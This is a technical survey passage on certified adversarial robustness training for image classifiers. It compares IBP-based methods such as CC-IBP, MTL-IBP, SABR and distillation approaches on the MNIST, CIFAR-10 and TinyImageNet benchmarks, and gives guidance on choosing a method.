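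In an example with three classes, the two wrong classes trail the correct one by 3 and 1 at the attacked image, so a = (−3, −1). The IBP bounds are u = (1, 2). Then L_adv = ln(1 + e⁻³ + e⁻¹) = 0.35 and L_ver = ln(1 + e + e²) = 2.41. For α = 0.5, CC-IBP first mixes a and u to get (−1, 0.5).

| | α = 0.1 | α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| CC-IBP | 0.45 | 1.10 |
| MTL-IBP | 0.55 | 1.38 |
| Exp-IBP | 0.42 | 0.92 |

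For cross-entropy, the MTL-IBP loss is always at least as large as the CC-IBP and Exp-IBP losses at the same α. The difference can be large when the network resists attacks well but has loose bounds. With a single wrong class, a = −10, u = 4 and α = 0.5, the loss is 2.01 for MTL-IBP, 0.05 for CC-IBP and 0.01 for Exp-IBP, so only MTL-IBP still strongly penalizes the loose bound.

The losses also respond differently to very loose bounds. If L_ver is 100, a weight of 0.01 adds 1 to the MTL-IBP loss. In Exp-IBP, the relative change in the loss depends only on the relative change in L_ver. Halving L_ver at α = 0.1 lowers the Exp-IBP loss by about 7%, whether L_ver starts at 100 or at 2. This is one reason the best α differs between the methods.

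The next table lists the α chosen for CNN7, followed by the network's clean and certified accuracy. The certified accuracy comes from a complete verifier, and the ImageNet images are 64 × 64 pixels.

| Data and ε | CC-IBP | MTL-IBP | Exp-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 0.01: 80.09% / 63.78% | 0.004: 80.11% / 63.24% | 0.095: 80.61% / 61.65% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.5: 53.71% / 35.27% | 0.5: 53.35% / 35.44% | 0.5: 53.97% / 35.04% |
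| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 0.01: 38.61% / 26.39% | 0.01: 37.56% / 26.09% | 0.04: 38.71% / 26.18% |
| ImageNet, 1/255 | 0.05: 19.62% / 11.87% | 0.05: 20.15% / 12.13% | 0.05: 22.73% / 13.30% |

The choice of formula matters less than the choice of α. When the researchers tuned SABR in the same way on TinyImageNet and ImageNet, its results were similar. Exp-IBP's lead on ImageNet is partly an artefact, because the researchers ran the complete verifier only on networks with α of at least 0.05, and the other two methods might have done better with a smaller α. They also tuned on the same images they used for the final results, as is common in this field, so all the figures are somewhat optimistic.

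A small α is enough at small radii because the complete verifier can compensate for loose bounds there. At 8/255, branching helps less, and training has to give the IBP bounds half the weight.

A more accurate estimate of the worst-case loss does not necessarily produce a better network, although the argument for SABR and TAPS relies on the assumption that it does. *Expressive Losses* tested this with CC-IBP, MTL-IBP and SABR on CIFAR-10 images held out from training. It used branch and bound, with 15 seconds per logit difference, to compute a reference value for the worst-case loss. The best networks came from training losses that were above the reference at 2/255 and below it at 8/255. The α that gave the most accurate estimate was therefore not always the best one.

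### How soundness is lost and regained

A verified loss below ln 2 ≈ 0.69 certifies an image, but a mixed loss below that threshold does not. In the example with three classes and α = 0.1, all three mixed losses are below 0.69, but both IBP bounds are positive, so IBP certifies nothing.

Some implementations depart further from sound bounds. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, SABR also multiplies the bounds of hidden neurons by 0.8 before each ReLU. In the two-neuron network with b = 1, this would lower the upper bound from 1.4 to 1.12, although each neuron can reach 1.4. At the same setting, CC-IBP, MTL-IBP and Exp-IBP instead compute bounds for a radius of 2/255 but run their attacks over a radius of 4.2/255. The attacked image can then lie outside the box that the bounds cover, so L_adv can exceed L_ver.

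These training methods do not weaken the final certificates. The verifier starts from the finished weights and the full box of radius ε, and it does not use the training loss or the attacked images. A sound verifier's proof is therefore as valid for a SABR network as for an IBP-trained one. The verification run must use radius ε, not λε, and must omit the factor of 0.8.

### Learning from an adversarially trained teacher

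Two papers from 2026 use distillation to train certified networks, with an adversarially trained network as the teacher. In both, the teacher has the same architecture as the student, and its weights stay fixed while the student trains.

De Palma matches the values of the last hidden layer. The method, CC-Dist, adds the teacher penalty described earlier to the CC-IBP loss:

L = L_CC-IBP + β · penalty

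Here β is 5 divided by the number of neurons in the last hidden layer, which is about 0.01 for CNN7. The last layer is linear, so applying the IBP rule to the penalty's mixed bounds on the hidden neurons gives exactly the mixed logit differences in the CC-IBP loss.

The table shows the change from CC-IBP to CC-Dist, averaged over six runs. AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, provides the third column.

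| Data and ε | Clean | Under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.83% → 81.59% | 69.03% → 70.62% | 63.51% → 64.43% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.13% → 55.18% | 36.06% → 36.40% | 34.89% → 35.05% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.31% → 43.86% | 30.00% → 32.30% | 26.45% → 27.61% |
| ImageNet, 1/255 | 26.41% → 28.62% | 16.75% → 18.35% | 13.56% → 14.12% |

All the gains are larger than the variation between runs, except those in accuracy under attack and certified accuracy at 8/255. De Palma attributes the weaker effect there to the greater distance between teacher and student. At 8/255, the teacher's clean accuracy was 78.16% and the student's was 55.13%, while at 2/255 they were 88.23% and 81.55%. The verifier proved the 2/255 teacher robust on only 1.2% of the first 500 test images, against 64.4% for the student.

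Distillation also helped SABR, MTL-IBP and IBP-R on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and on TinyImageNet. Clean accuracy rose by 1.4 to 3.1 percentage points and certified accuracy by 0.8 to 1.1 points. However, only MTL-IBP's certified gains clearly exceeded the variation between runs. At 8/255, neither SABR nor MTL-IBP clearly benefited.

Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, match the predicted class probabilities instead. Their loss, AD-CERT, is

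L = (1 − α) · KL(P_teacher(x) ‖ P_student(x_adv)) + α · L_ver

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and x_adv is an image that an attack on the student finds. The student should give the attacked image the same probabilities that the teacher gives the original. The teacher has no effect on the IBP term.

AD-CERT differs from MTL-IBP only in the target of the adversarial part. MTL-IBP trains towards the correct label alone, so its adversarial loss keeps falling as the gap between the correct logit and the others grows. AD-CERT trains towards a teacher's probabilities, which gives the gap a finite target. If the teacher gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 and another class 0.05, the best difference between their logits is ln(0.9/0.05) ≈ 2.9. Melis and colleagues suggest that this makes the loss smoother. AD-CERT's adversarial term is not a lower bound on the worst-case loss,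 so AD-CERT does not meet the definition of an expressive loss.

The next table compares the two methods. The MTL-IBP results come from *CTBENCH*, whose code Melis and colleagues extended.

| Data and ε | Clean, MTL-IBP | Clean, AD-CERT | Certified, MTL-IBP | Certified, AD-CERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.18% | 99.25% | 98.37% | 98.53% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.74% | 98.85% | 93.90% | 93.98% |
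| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 78.82% | 79.21% | 64.41% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.28% | 53.69% | 35.41% | 35.84% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 35.97% | 40.06% | 27.73% | 28.19% |

The clearest gain is four points of clean accuracy on TinyImageNet. The gains in certified accuracy are all below 0.7 points. In De Palma's repeated runs, the 95% confidence intervals for certified accuracy extended 0.2 to 0.5 points on either side of the mean, so some of these gains may be due to chance.

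Melis and colleagues also trained CC-Dist with their own teachers and code. AD-CERT's certified accuracy was 5.4 points higher on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, 1.05 points higher at 8/255 and 4.1 points higher on TinyImageNet, while CC-Dist had higher clean accuracy each time. This comparison favours AD-CERT because both methods used settings chosen for it. In De Palma's own experiments, CC-Dist reached 64.60% at 2/255, close to AD-CERT's 65.08%.

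The student's performance depends heavily on what it has to match and on which images. Melis and colleagues tested several targets without any IBP term. When the student matched the teacher's probabilities only on unperturbed CIFAR-10 images, it became slightly more accurate than the teacher, but its accuracy under attack fell from 72.41% to 30.72% at 2/255 and from 42.48% to 0.52% at 8/255. Matching the probabilities on attacked images kept accuracy under attack within about one point of the teacher's. The teacher's robustness also matters, as De Palma obtained worse results with teachers trained only on unperturbed images.

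### Weights that are too low or too high

If the bounds have too little weight, the network stays robust against attacks but becomes too hard to verify. Mao and colleagues showed this by raising the TAPS weight w on MNIST at ε = 0.3. The last row shows training without the IBP loss.

| TAPS weight | Clean | Under attack | Certified | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP loss only | 97.6% | 93.37% | 93.15% | 2.3 s |
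| 5 | 97.94% | 94.01% | 93.62% | 6.9 s |
| 10 | 98.25% | 94.43% | 93.02% | 15.7 s |
| 15 | 98.53% | 95.00% | 91.55% | 42.8 s |
| 20 | 98.75% | 94.33% | 82.67% | 73.7 s |
| TAPS loss only | 98.5% | 94.50% | 17.50% | 817.1 s |

For the last three rows, the verifier covered only part of the test set within two days. The first sign of the collapse is the verification time, which more than doubles between weights of 5 and 10, while certified accuracy falls by only 0.6 points. The gap between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy then widens quickly. Clean accuracy and accuracy under attack do not predict the collapse.

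A complete verifier can still certify many images when IBP certifies none, so a fall in IBP-certified accuracy is not a reliable warning that α is too low. When α is too low, the complete verifier also certifies fewer images. As Melis and colleagues lowered α in AD-CERT from 0.05 to 0.0005 on TinyImageNet, clean accuracy and accuracy under attack kept rising, while certified accuracy rose and then dropped sharply.

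The weight β in CC-Dist has a similar limit. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, clean accuracy and accuracy under attack rose steadily as β increased, but certified accuracy peaked at an intermediate β.

If training puts too much weight on the bounds, clean accuracy and accuracy under attack both fall. IBP then certifies almost as many images as branch and bound, and nearly every image that survives an attack is also certified. More verification time would certify few additional images, because few are still undecided. Lowering α or λ is the remedy, unless IBP has to be the only verifier.

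The range of α that avoids both failures can be narrow. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the best trade-offs lay near α = 0.01 for CC-IBP, between 0.001 and 0.01 for MTL-IBP, and in a small region around 0.1 for Exp-IBP. A search should therefore cover several orders of magnitude first, and use held-out training images. Since attacks alone can't detect a weight that is too low, the search should also run the complete verifier on each candidate network, using at least a few hundred of these images.

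## Comparing methods on image benchmarks and choosing one

Finding the best weight for one method doesn't show whether another method would have done better. Scores from separate papers often don't show this either, because the papers differ in more than the training method. Two recent studies trained the main methods under common conditions. In both, the choice of method matters a lot on colour images at small radii and much less at 8/255.

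### The standard test

Most recent papers on certified training use CNN7. It starts with five convolutional layers of 64, 64, 128, 128 and 128 filters, followed by a linear layer of 512 neurons and a linear output layer. Batch normalisation and a ReLU follow every layer except the last. The usual datasets and radii are:

| Data | Image size | Classes | Training images | Radii |
|---|---|---|---|---|
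| MNIST | 28 × 28, grey | 10 | 60,000 | 0.1 and 0.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 32 × 32, colour | 10 | 50,000 | 2/255 and 8/255 |
| TinyImageNet | 64 × 64, colour | 200 | 100,000 | 1/255 |

Papers usually report accuracy on 10,000 further images per dataset, so a difference of 0.1 percentage points is ten images.

### What a fair comparison has to fix

The verifier can affect certified accuracy more than the training method does. For one SABR network at 2/255, Mao and colleagues certified 12.12% of images with IBP and 63.61% with MN-BaB, a complete verifier. The choice among complete verifiers matters much less, as MN-BaB and Oval disagreed on only 15 of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images at 2/255.

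The time limit per image must also be the same. A longer limit can only add certificates, and it adds most for networks that need a lot of branching. Training length also matters because a slower ramp-up can improve the result.

Tuning is harder to equalise. If researchers tune a new method carefully but copy the old method's score from an earlier paper, the new method will tend to win. They also need separate images for tuning and for the final score, because otherwise they favour settings that happen to suit the test images. Picking the best random seed has a similar effect. Mao and colleagues report that earlier papers published only the best result from three seeds.

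### Retuning the older methods

*CTBENCH* (ICML 2025) implements the main methods in one library. They all use CNN7, one fixed seed, the same number of epochs for a given benchmark, the same sequence of verifiers ending with MN-BaB, and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. For each method, Mao and colleagues searched a grid of settings, including the weight of the clean loss, the training radius and the L1 penalty on the weights. The table gives clean and certified accuracy in percent.

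| Method | MNIST, 0.1 | MNIST, 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 98.87 / 98.26 | 98.54 / 93.80 | 67.49 / 55.99 | 48.51 / 35.28 | 26.77 / 19.82 |
| CROWN-IBP | 98.94 / 98.21 | 98.48 / 93.90 | 67.60 / 57.11 | 48.25 / 32.59 | 28.44 / 22.14 |
| SABR | 99.08 / 98.40 | 98.66 / 93.68 | 77.86 / 63.61 | 52.71 / 35.34 | 30.58 / 20.96 |
| TAPS | 99.16 / 98.52 | 98.56 / 93.95 | 74.44 / 61.27 | 49.96 / 35.25 | 28.64 / 21.58 |
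| STAPS | 99.11 / 98.47 | 98.74 / 93.64 | 77.05 / 64.21 | 51.49 / 35.11 | 30.63 / 22.31 |
| MTL-IBP | 99.18 / 98.37 | 98.74 / 93.90 | 78.82 / 64.41 | 54.28 / 35.41 | 35.97 / 27.73 |

With ordinary training, CNN7 reaches 91.27% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. The most accurate certified network in the table scores 12 points lower at 2/255 and 37 points lower at 8/255.

Once all the methods were well tuned, the newer ones lost most of their lead over IBP where it had been small. On MNIST at radius 0.3, the best of the four newer methods (SABR, TAPS, STAPS and MTL-IBP) certified 0.52 points more than IBP in the original papers, but only 0.15 points more in *CTBENCH*. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the lead shrank from 0.47 to 0.13 points. At small radii, the newer methods kept most of their lead, which fell from 10.4 to 8.4 points on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and from 8.2 to 7.9 on TinyImageNet.

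For IBP on MNIST at a perturbation radius of 0.3, most of the improvement in certified accuracy came from tuning the settings. The published accuracy was 93.10%. The same settings gave 93.18% in the new library, and tuning raised this to 93.80%.

The remaining leads at 8/255 are too small to rank the methods. Over three seeds, certified accuracy averaged 34.99% for IBP, 34.97% for SABR and 35.23% for MTL-IBP, with standard deviations between 0.18 and 0.62 points.

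The methods also tend to succeed and fail on the same images, so switching methods does little for the hardest ones. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, all six networks were certifiably robust on 4,311 test images and none on 2,350. If the networks had failed independently, these counts would have been about 507 and 35.

### Fronts instead of single scores

*CTBENCH* selected settings mainly for certified accuracy. One score doesn't show what a method would offer someone who needs more clean accuracy. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen and colleagues therefore compare Pareto fronts. A network is on the front if no other network is at least as good on both clean and certified accuracy and better on at least one.

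They searched automatically for these networks, training them with IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP. The search varied settings including the optimiser, the learning rate, the length of the warm-up and ramp-up, the training radius and each method's own weights. Each search began with ten random configurations. A statistical model then predicted the accuracies of untried configurations, and the search trained the one predicted to extend the front most. They ran three searches of 100 trials for each method on each benchmark.

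The search used fast incomplete verifiers to estimate certified accuracy. Afterwards, α,β-CROWN checked networks from the front with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The table gives clean and certified accuracy in percent for the two ends of each front and a point near the middle.

| Data and ε | Method | Highest clean | Middle | Highest certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 75.26 / 54.29 | 71.40 / 55.54 | 69.18 / 55.99 |
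| | CROWN-IBP | 79.49 / 54.13 | 77.69 / 57.11 | 76.33 / 60.94 |
| | SABR | 83.10 / 60.03 | 81.96 / 64.11 | 79.90 / 64.49 |
| | MTL-IBP | 81.54 / 62.82 | 79.87 / 64.54 | 79.10 / 64.61 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 62.20 / 28.33 | 56.87 / 32.83 | 50.98 / 35.35 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 61.43 / 28.72 | 55.11 / 33.77 | 49.73 / 34.78 |
| | SABR | 59.12 / 28.68 | 58.12 / 31.55 | 54.93 / 34.96 |
| | MTL-IBP | 58.82 / 32.55 | 55.03 / 34.72 | 51.87 / 35.74 |
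| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 34.24 / 20.79 | 32.12 / 21.60 | 31.92 / 21.82 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 32.38 / 20.71 | 31.21 / 20.96 | 30.82 / 22.20 |
| | SABR | 42.27 / 23.13 | 42.10 / 27.42 | 40.61 / 28.86 |
| | MTL-IBP | 39.80 / 30.45 | – | 39.75 / 30.67 |

At small radii, SABR tends to give the highest clean accuracy and MTL-IBP the highest certified accuracy. On TinyImageNet, SABR is 2.5 points ahead on clean accuracy and MTL-IBP is 1.8 points ahead on certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, MTL-IBP's lead in certified accuracy is only 0.12 points, so SABR is at least as good a choice there.

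At 8/255, all four methods have networks on the joint front. Plain IBP gives the highest clean accuracy, and its best certified accuracy is only 0.39 points below MTL-IBP's. Changing only IBP's settings moves clean accuracy by 11 points and certified accuracy by 7, so the settings matter more than the method here. On MNIST at 0.3, a retuned IBP network reached 98.52% clean and 94.00% certified accuracy, even though the verifier had only 300 seconds per image.

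The old methods improved partly because the search kept more weight on the clean loss. In the middle IBP network at 2/255, the clean loss still had weight 0.66 at the end of the ramp-up, while many recent papers had dropped it. CROWN-IBP gained the most. *CTBENCH* had reported 67.60% clean and 57.11% certified accuracy for it at 2/255, and the new search found a network with 76.33% clean and 60.94% certified accuracy.

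On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, SABR benefited from a longer ramp-up and MTL-IBP from a longer warm-up. For both methods, training at a larger radius than the test radius also helped set the balance between clean and certified accuracy. The middle SABR network at 2/255 trained at 1.55 times the test radius, but with a subselection ratio of only 0.012.

A full search isn't always necessary. Kaulen and colleagues also took published settings for MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 and varied only α, over 20 values. Under CROWN evaluation, the resulting fronts were competitive with those from the full search, although the full search found some better networks at 2/255. This shortcut depends on good settings for similar data already being known.

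### How far to trust the fronts

Kaulen and colleagues tuned on the test set for their main results, to match common practice. They then repeated the CIFAR-10 searches with a fifth of the training images held out for tuning. Every front was worse at 2/255, as was almost every point at 8/255. They conclude that earlier evaluations substantially overestimated how well these methods work on new images. Holding out images can also leave fewer for training, which may explain some of the drop.

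Chance also affects which networks reach the front, because the search trains each configuration only once. When Kaulen and colleagues retrained the configurations with three seeds, some turned out worse than others on both measures. The largest standard deviation was about 0.5 points, and they treat smaller differences from earlier results as insignificant.

The fast verifiers rank networks less reliably at small radii. For MTL-IBP at 2/255, the rank correlation between their estimates and the final certified accuracies was 0.33, where 1 means identical rankings. This figure comes from ten networks, but it suggests that the search may have missed some good ones. At 8/255, the correlations were between 0.84 and 1.

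The search range may also have limited SABR's certified accuracy at 8/255. The SABR network with the highest certified accuracy used a subselection ratio of 0.5, the largest value the new search allowed, and certified 34.96% of images. *CTBENCH* used a ratio of 0.7 and certified 35.34%.

On CIFAR-10, cutting the time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image preserved the fronts. At 2/255, this reduced total verification time from 1,311 to 208 hours for MTL-IBP and from 1,585 to 227 hours for SABR. These are six- to sevenfold reductions, although Kaulen and colleagues describe them as more than tenfold. TinyImageNet required a limit of 250 seconds. Longer limits still raise certified accuracy, so it makes sense to choose a network with a short limit and run the final test with a long one.

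Reducing the number of trials did more harm. Fifty trials per search usually gave a good approximation, but some important improvements appeared only after 75.

### The best current scores

Neither comparison included the two distillation methods, AD-CERT and CC-Dist. The next table adds their published scores and lists selected CNN7 results. For each listed result, no other result in these papers is better on both measures.

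| Data and ε | Method | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | AD-CERT | 99.25% | 98.53% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | AD-CERT | 98.85% | 93.98% |
| | IBP, retuned | 98.52% | 94.00% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | AD-CERT | 79.21% | 65.08% |
| | CC-Dist | 81.55% | 64.60% |
| | SABR, retuned | 81.96% | 64.11% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | AD-CERT | 53.69% | 35.84% |
| | CC-Dist | 55.13% | 35.52% |
| | MTL-IBP, retuned | 58.82% | 32.55% |
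| | IBP, retuned | 62.20% | 28.33% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | MTL-IBP, retuned | 39.75% | 30.67% |
| | SABR, retuned | 40.61% | 28.86% |
| | CC-Dist | 43.78% | 27.88% |

Melis and colleagues call AD-CERT the best method for ReLU networks on all five benchmarks, but they compared it with the scores in *CTBENCH*. On TinyImageNet, AD-CERT certifies 28.19% of images, 2.5 percentage points fewer than the retuned MTL-IBP. They did little tuning, though, so a search of 300 trials might improve AD-CERT too.

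At 8/255, SortNet does better than all of these, with 54.84% clean and 40.39% certified accuracy. Unlike the others, it has an architecture that prevents its outputs from changing by more than its inputs do. It is much weaker than the others at small radii, with a certified accuracy of 56.94% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 18.18% on TinyImageNet.

### Choosing a method

The choice of method depends first on which verifier there is time to run. A complete verifier can take minutes per image, which is acceptable for testing a network before release. A system that needs a certificate for every image as it arrives may have time only for IBP. The table shows how much the verifier matters for the *CTBENCH* networks on CIFAR-10 at 2/255.

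| Training | Clean | Certified by IBP | By CROWN-IBP | By MN-BaB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.49% | 54.22% | 54.57% | 55.99% |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.60% | 49.92% | 54.86% | 57.11% |
| TAPS | 74.44% | 28.22% | 50.14% | 61.27% |
| SABR | 77.86% | 12.12% | 44.79% | 63.61% |
| STAPS | 77.05% | 0.72% | 30.92% | 64.21% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 0.62% | 23.31% | 64.41% |

If IBP is the only verifier, IBP training is the best choice at this radius. The ranking almost reverses with a complete verifier.

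A full CROWN pass, which also uses linear relaxation for the hidden neurons, is a compromise. Kaulen and colleagues retrained networks with published settings and certified them with CROWN. MTL-IBP reached 80.04% clean and 50.09% certified accuracy, compared with 67.35% and 53.21% for IBP. A system that can run CROWN on each image therefore gains almost 13 points of clean accuracy and loses about 3 points of certified accuracy by using MTL-IBP instead of IBP.

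If a complete verifier is available, the perturbation radius and the required clean accuracy narrow the choice. On CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, SABR and the distillation methods are strong candidates, and SABR is simpler to set up because it doesn't need a teacher. On data like TinyImageNet, MTL-IBP suits users who put certified accuracy first, and CC-Dist suits those who need more clean accuracy.

At 8/255, IBP is a sensible method to try first because it needs no attacks during training, and adjusting κ covers most of the useful range of accuracies. MTL-IBP or distillation may then add a little certified accuracy. If the architecture isn't fixed, SortNet should be included in the comparison. On MNIST, the methods differ so little that the simplest one is usually good enough.

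Verification time can also be a reason to choose one of several similar networks. At 2/255, α,β-CROWN averaged 7 seconds per image on the IBP networks, 27 on CROWN-IBP, 47 on MTL-IBP and 52 on SABR. At 8/255, the averages were all between 9 and 16 seconds. Kaulen and colleagues argue that researchers should aim for networks that are quick to verify instead of using ever longer time limits to certify a few more images.

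### A worked case

Suppose a team has to sort small colour photographs into ten classes. The network must classify at least 80% of unperturbed images correctly, and the team wants to prove robustness at 2/255 for as many as possible before release. If its data behave like CIFAR-10, the tables leave these main candidates:

- SABR, with 81.96% clean and 64.11% certified accuracy
- CC-Dist, with 81.55% and 64.60%
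- MTL-IBP, with 81.54% and 62.82%

AD-CERT certifies more images but misses the clean accuracy requirement by 0.8 points. CC-Dist has 0.49 points higher certified accuracy than SABR and 0.41 points lower clean accuracy. Both differences are within the variation between seeds, so the team can reasonably choose SABR and avoid training a teacher.

Out of 10,000 images, the SABR network would classify 8,196 correctly, and the verifier would prove 6,411 of those robust. At 52 seconds per image, verifying all 10,000 would take about 145 hours on one GPU. Verifying a random 1,000 would take about 14 hours, but the estimate of certified accuracy would then have a standard error of 1.5 points. That is precise enough to detect a failed training run but not to distinguish SABR from CC-Dist.

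If the product also had to issue a certificate for each photograph within milliseconds, using IBP alone, the team would have to switch to the IBP-trained network, which has 67.49% clean accuracy and 54.22% certified by IBP. Out of 10,000 images, 1,447 fewer would be labeled correctly and 989 fewer would be certified than with the current choice. The network would also miss the 80% requirement, so the team would have to relax that requirement, find time for a stronger verifier or accept a smaller radius.

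### What the benchmarks leave out

The largest images in the standard test are those in TinyImageNet, at 64 × 64 pixels. The best certified accuracy on them is 30.67% at a perturbation radius of 1/255, compared with 65.08% on the smaller CIFAR-10 images at twice that radius, although TinyImageNet also has 20 times as many classes. The CNN7 network is also small by current standards.

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that IBP and linear relaxation need too much time and memory for complex networks or high-dimensional data. But IBP is fast, and its greater difficulty is keeping the bounds tight without losing too much accuracy.

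The certificates also cover only small, independent changes to each pixel. Moving an image sideways by one pixel can turn a black pixel at an edge white, a change of 255/255. Brightening every pixel by 5% of the full scale changes each one by almost 13/255, which is outside even the larger CIFAR-10 box. Cullen and colleagues give rotations and translations as examples of attacks that such certificates are unlikely to cover.

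Certified training sometimes helps with other changes, but not reliably. Mao and colleagues tested MNIST networks on 15 types of corruption that were not used in training. Certified training improved accuracy over ordinary training on many of them but failed on changes in brightness.

A certificate doesn't show that a prediction is correct either. A network that gives every image the same label is perfectly robust, but on ten equally common classes it is right only 10% of the time. Certified accuracy excludes wrong predictions because the test images have labels. Images seen in deployment don't, so a misclassified image can receive a certificate too. Cullen and colleagues point out that this includes images an attacker has already altered, and that attackers who can see the certificates can use them to guide their search for adversarial examples. They recommend showing certificates only to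 people with trusted access to the model.
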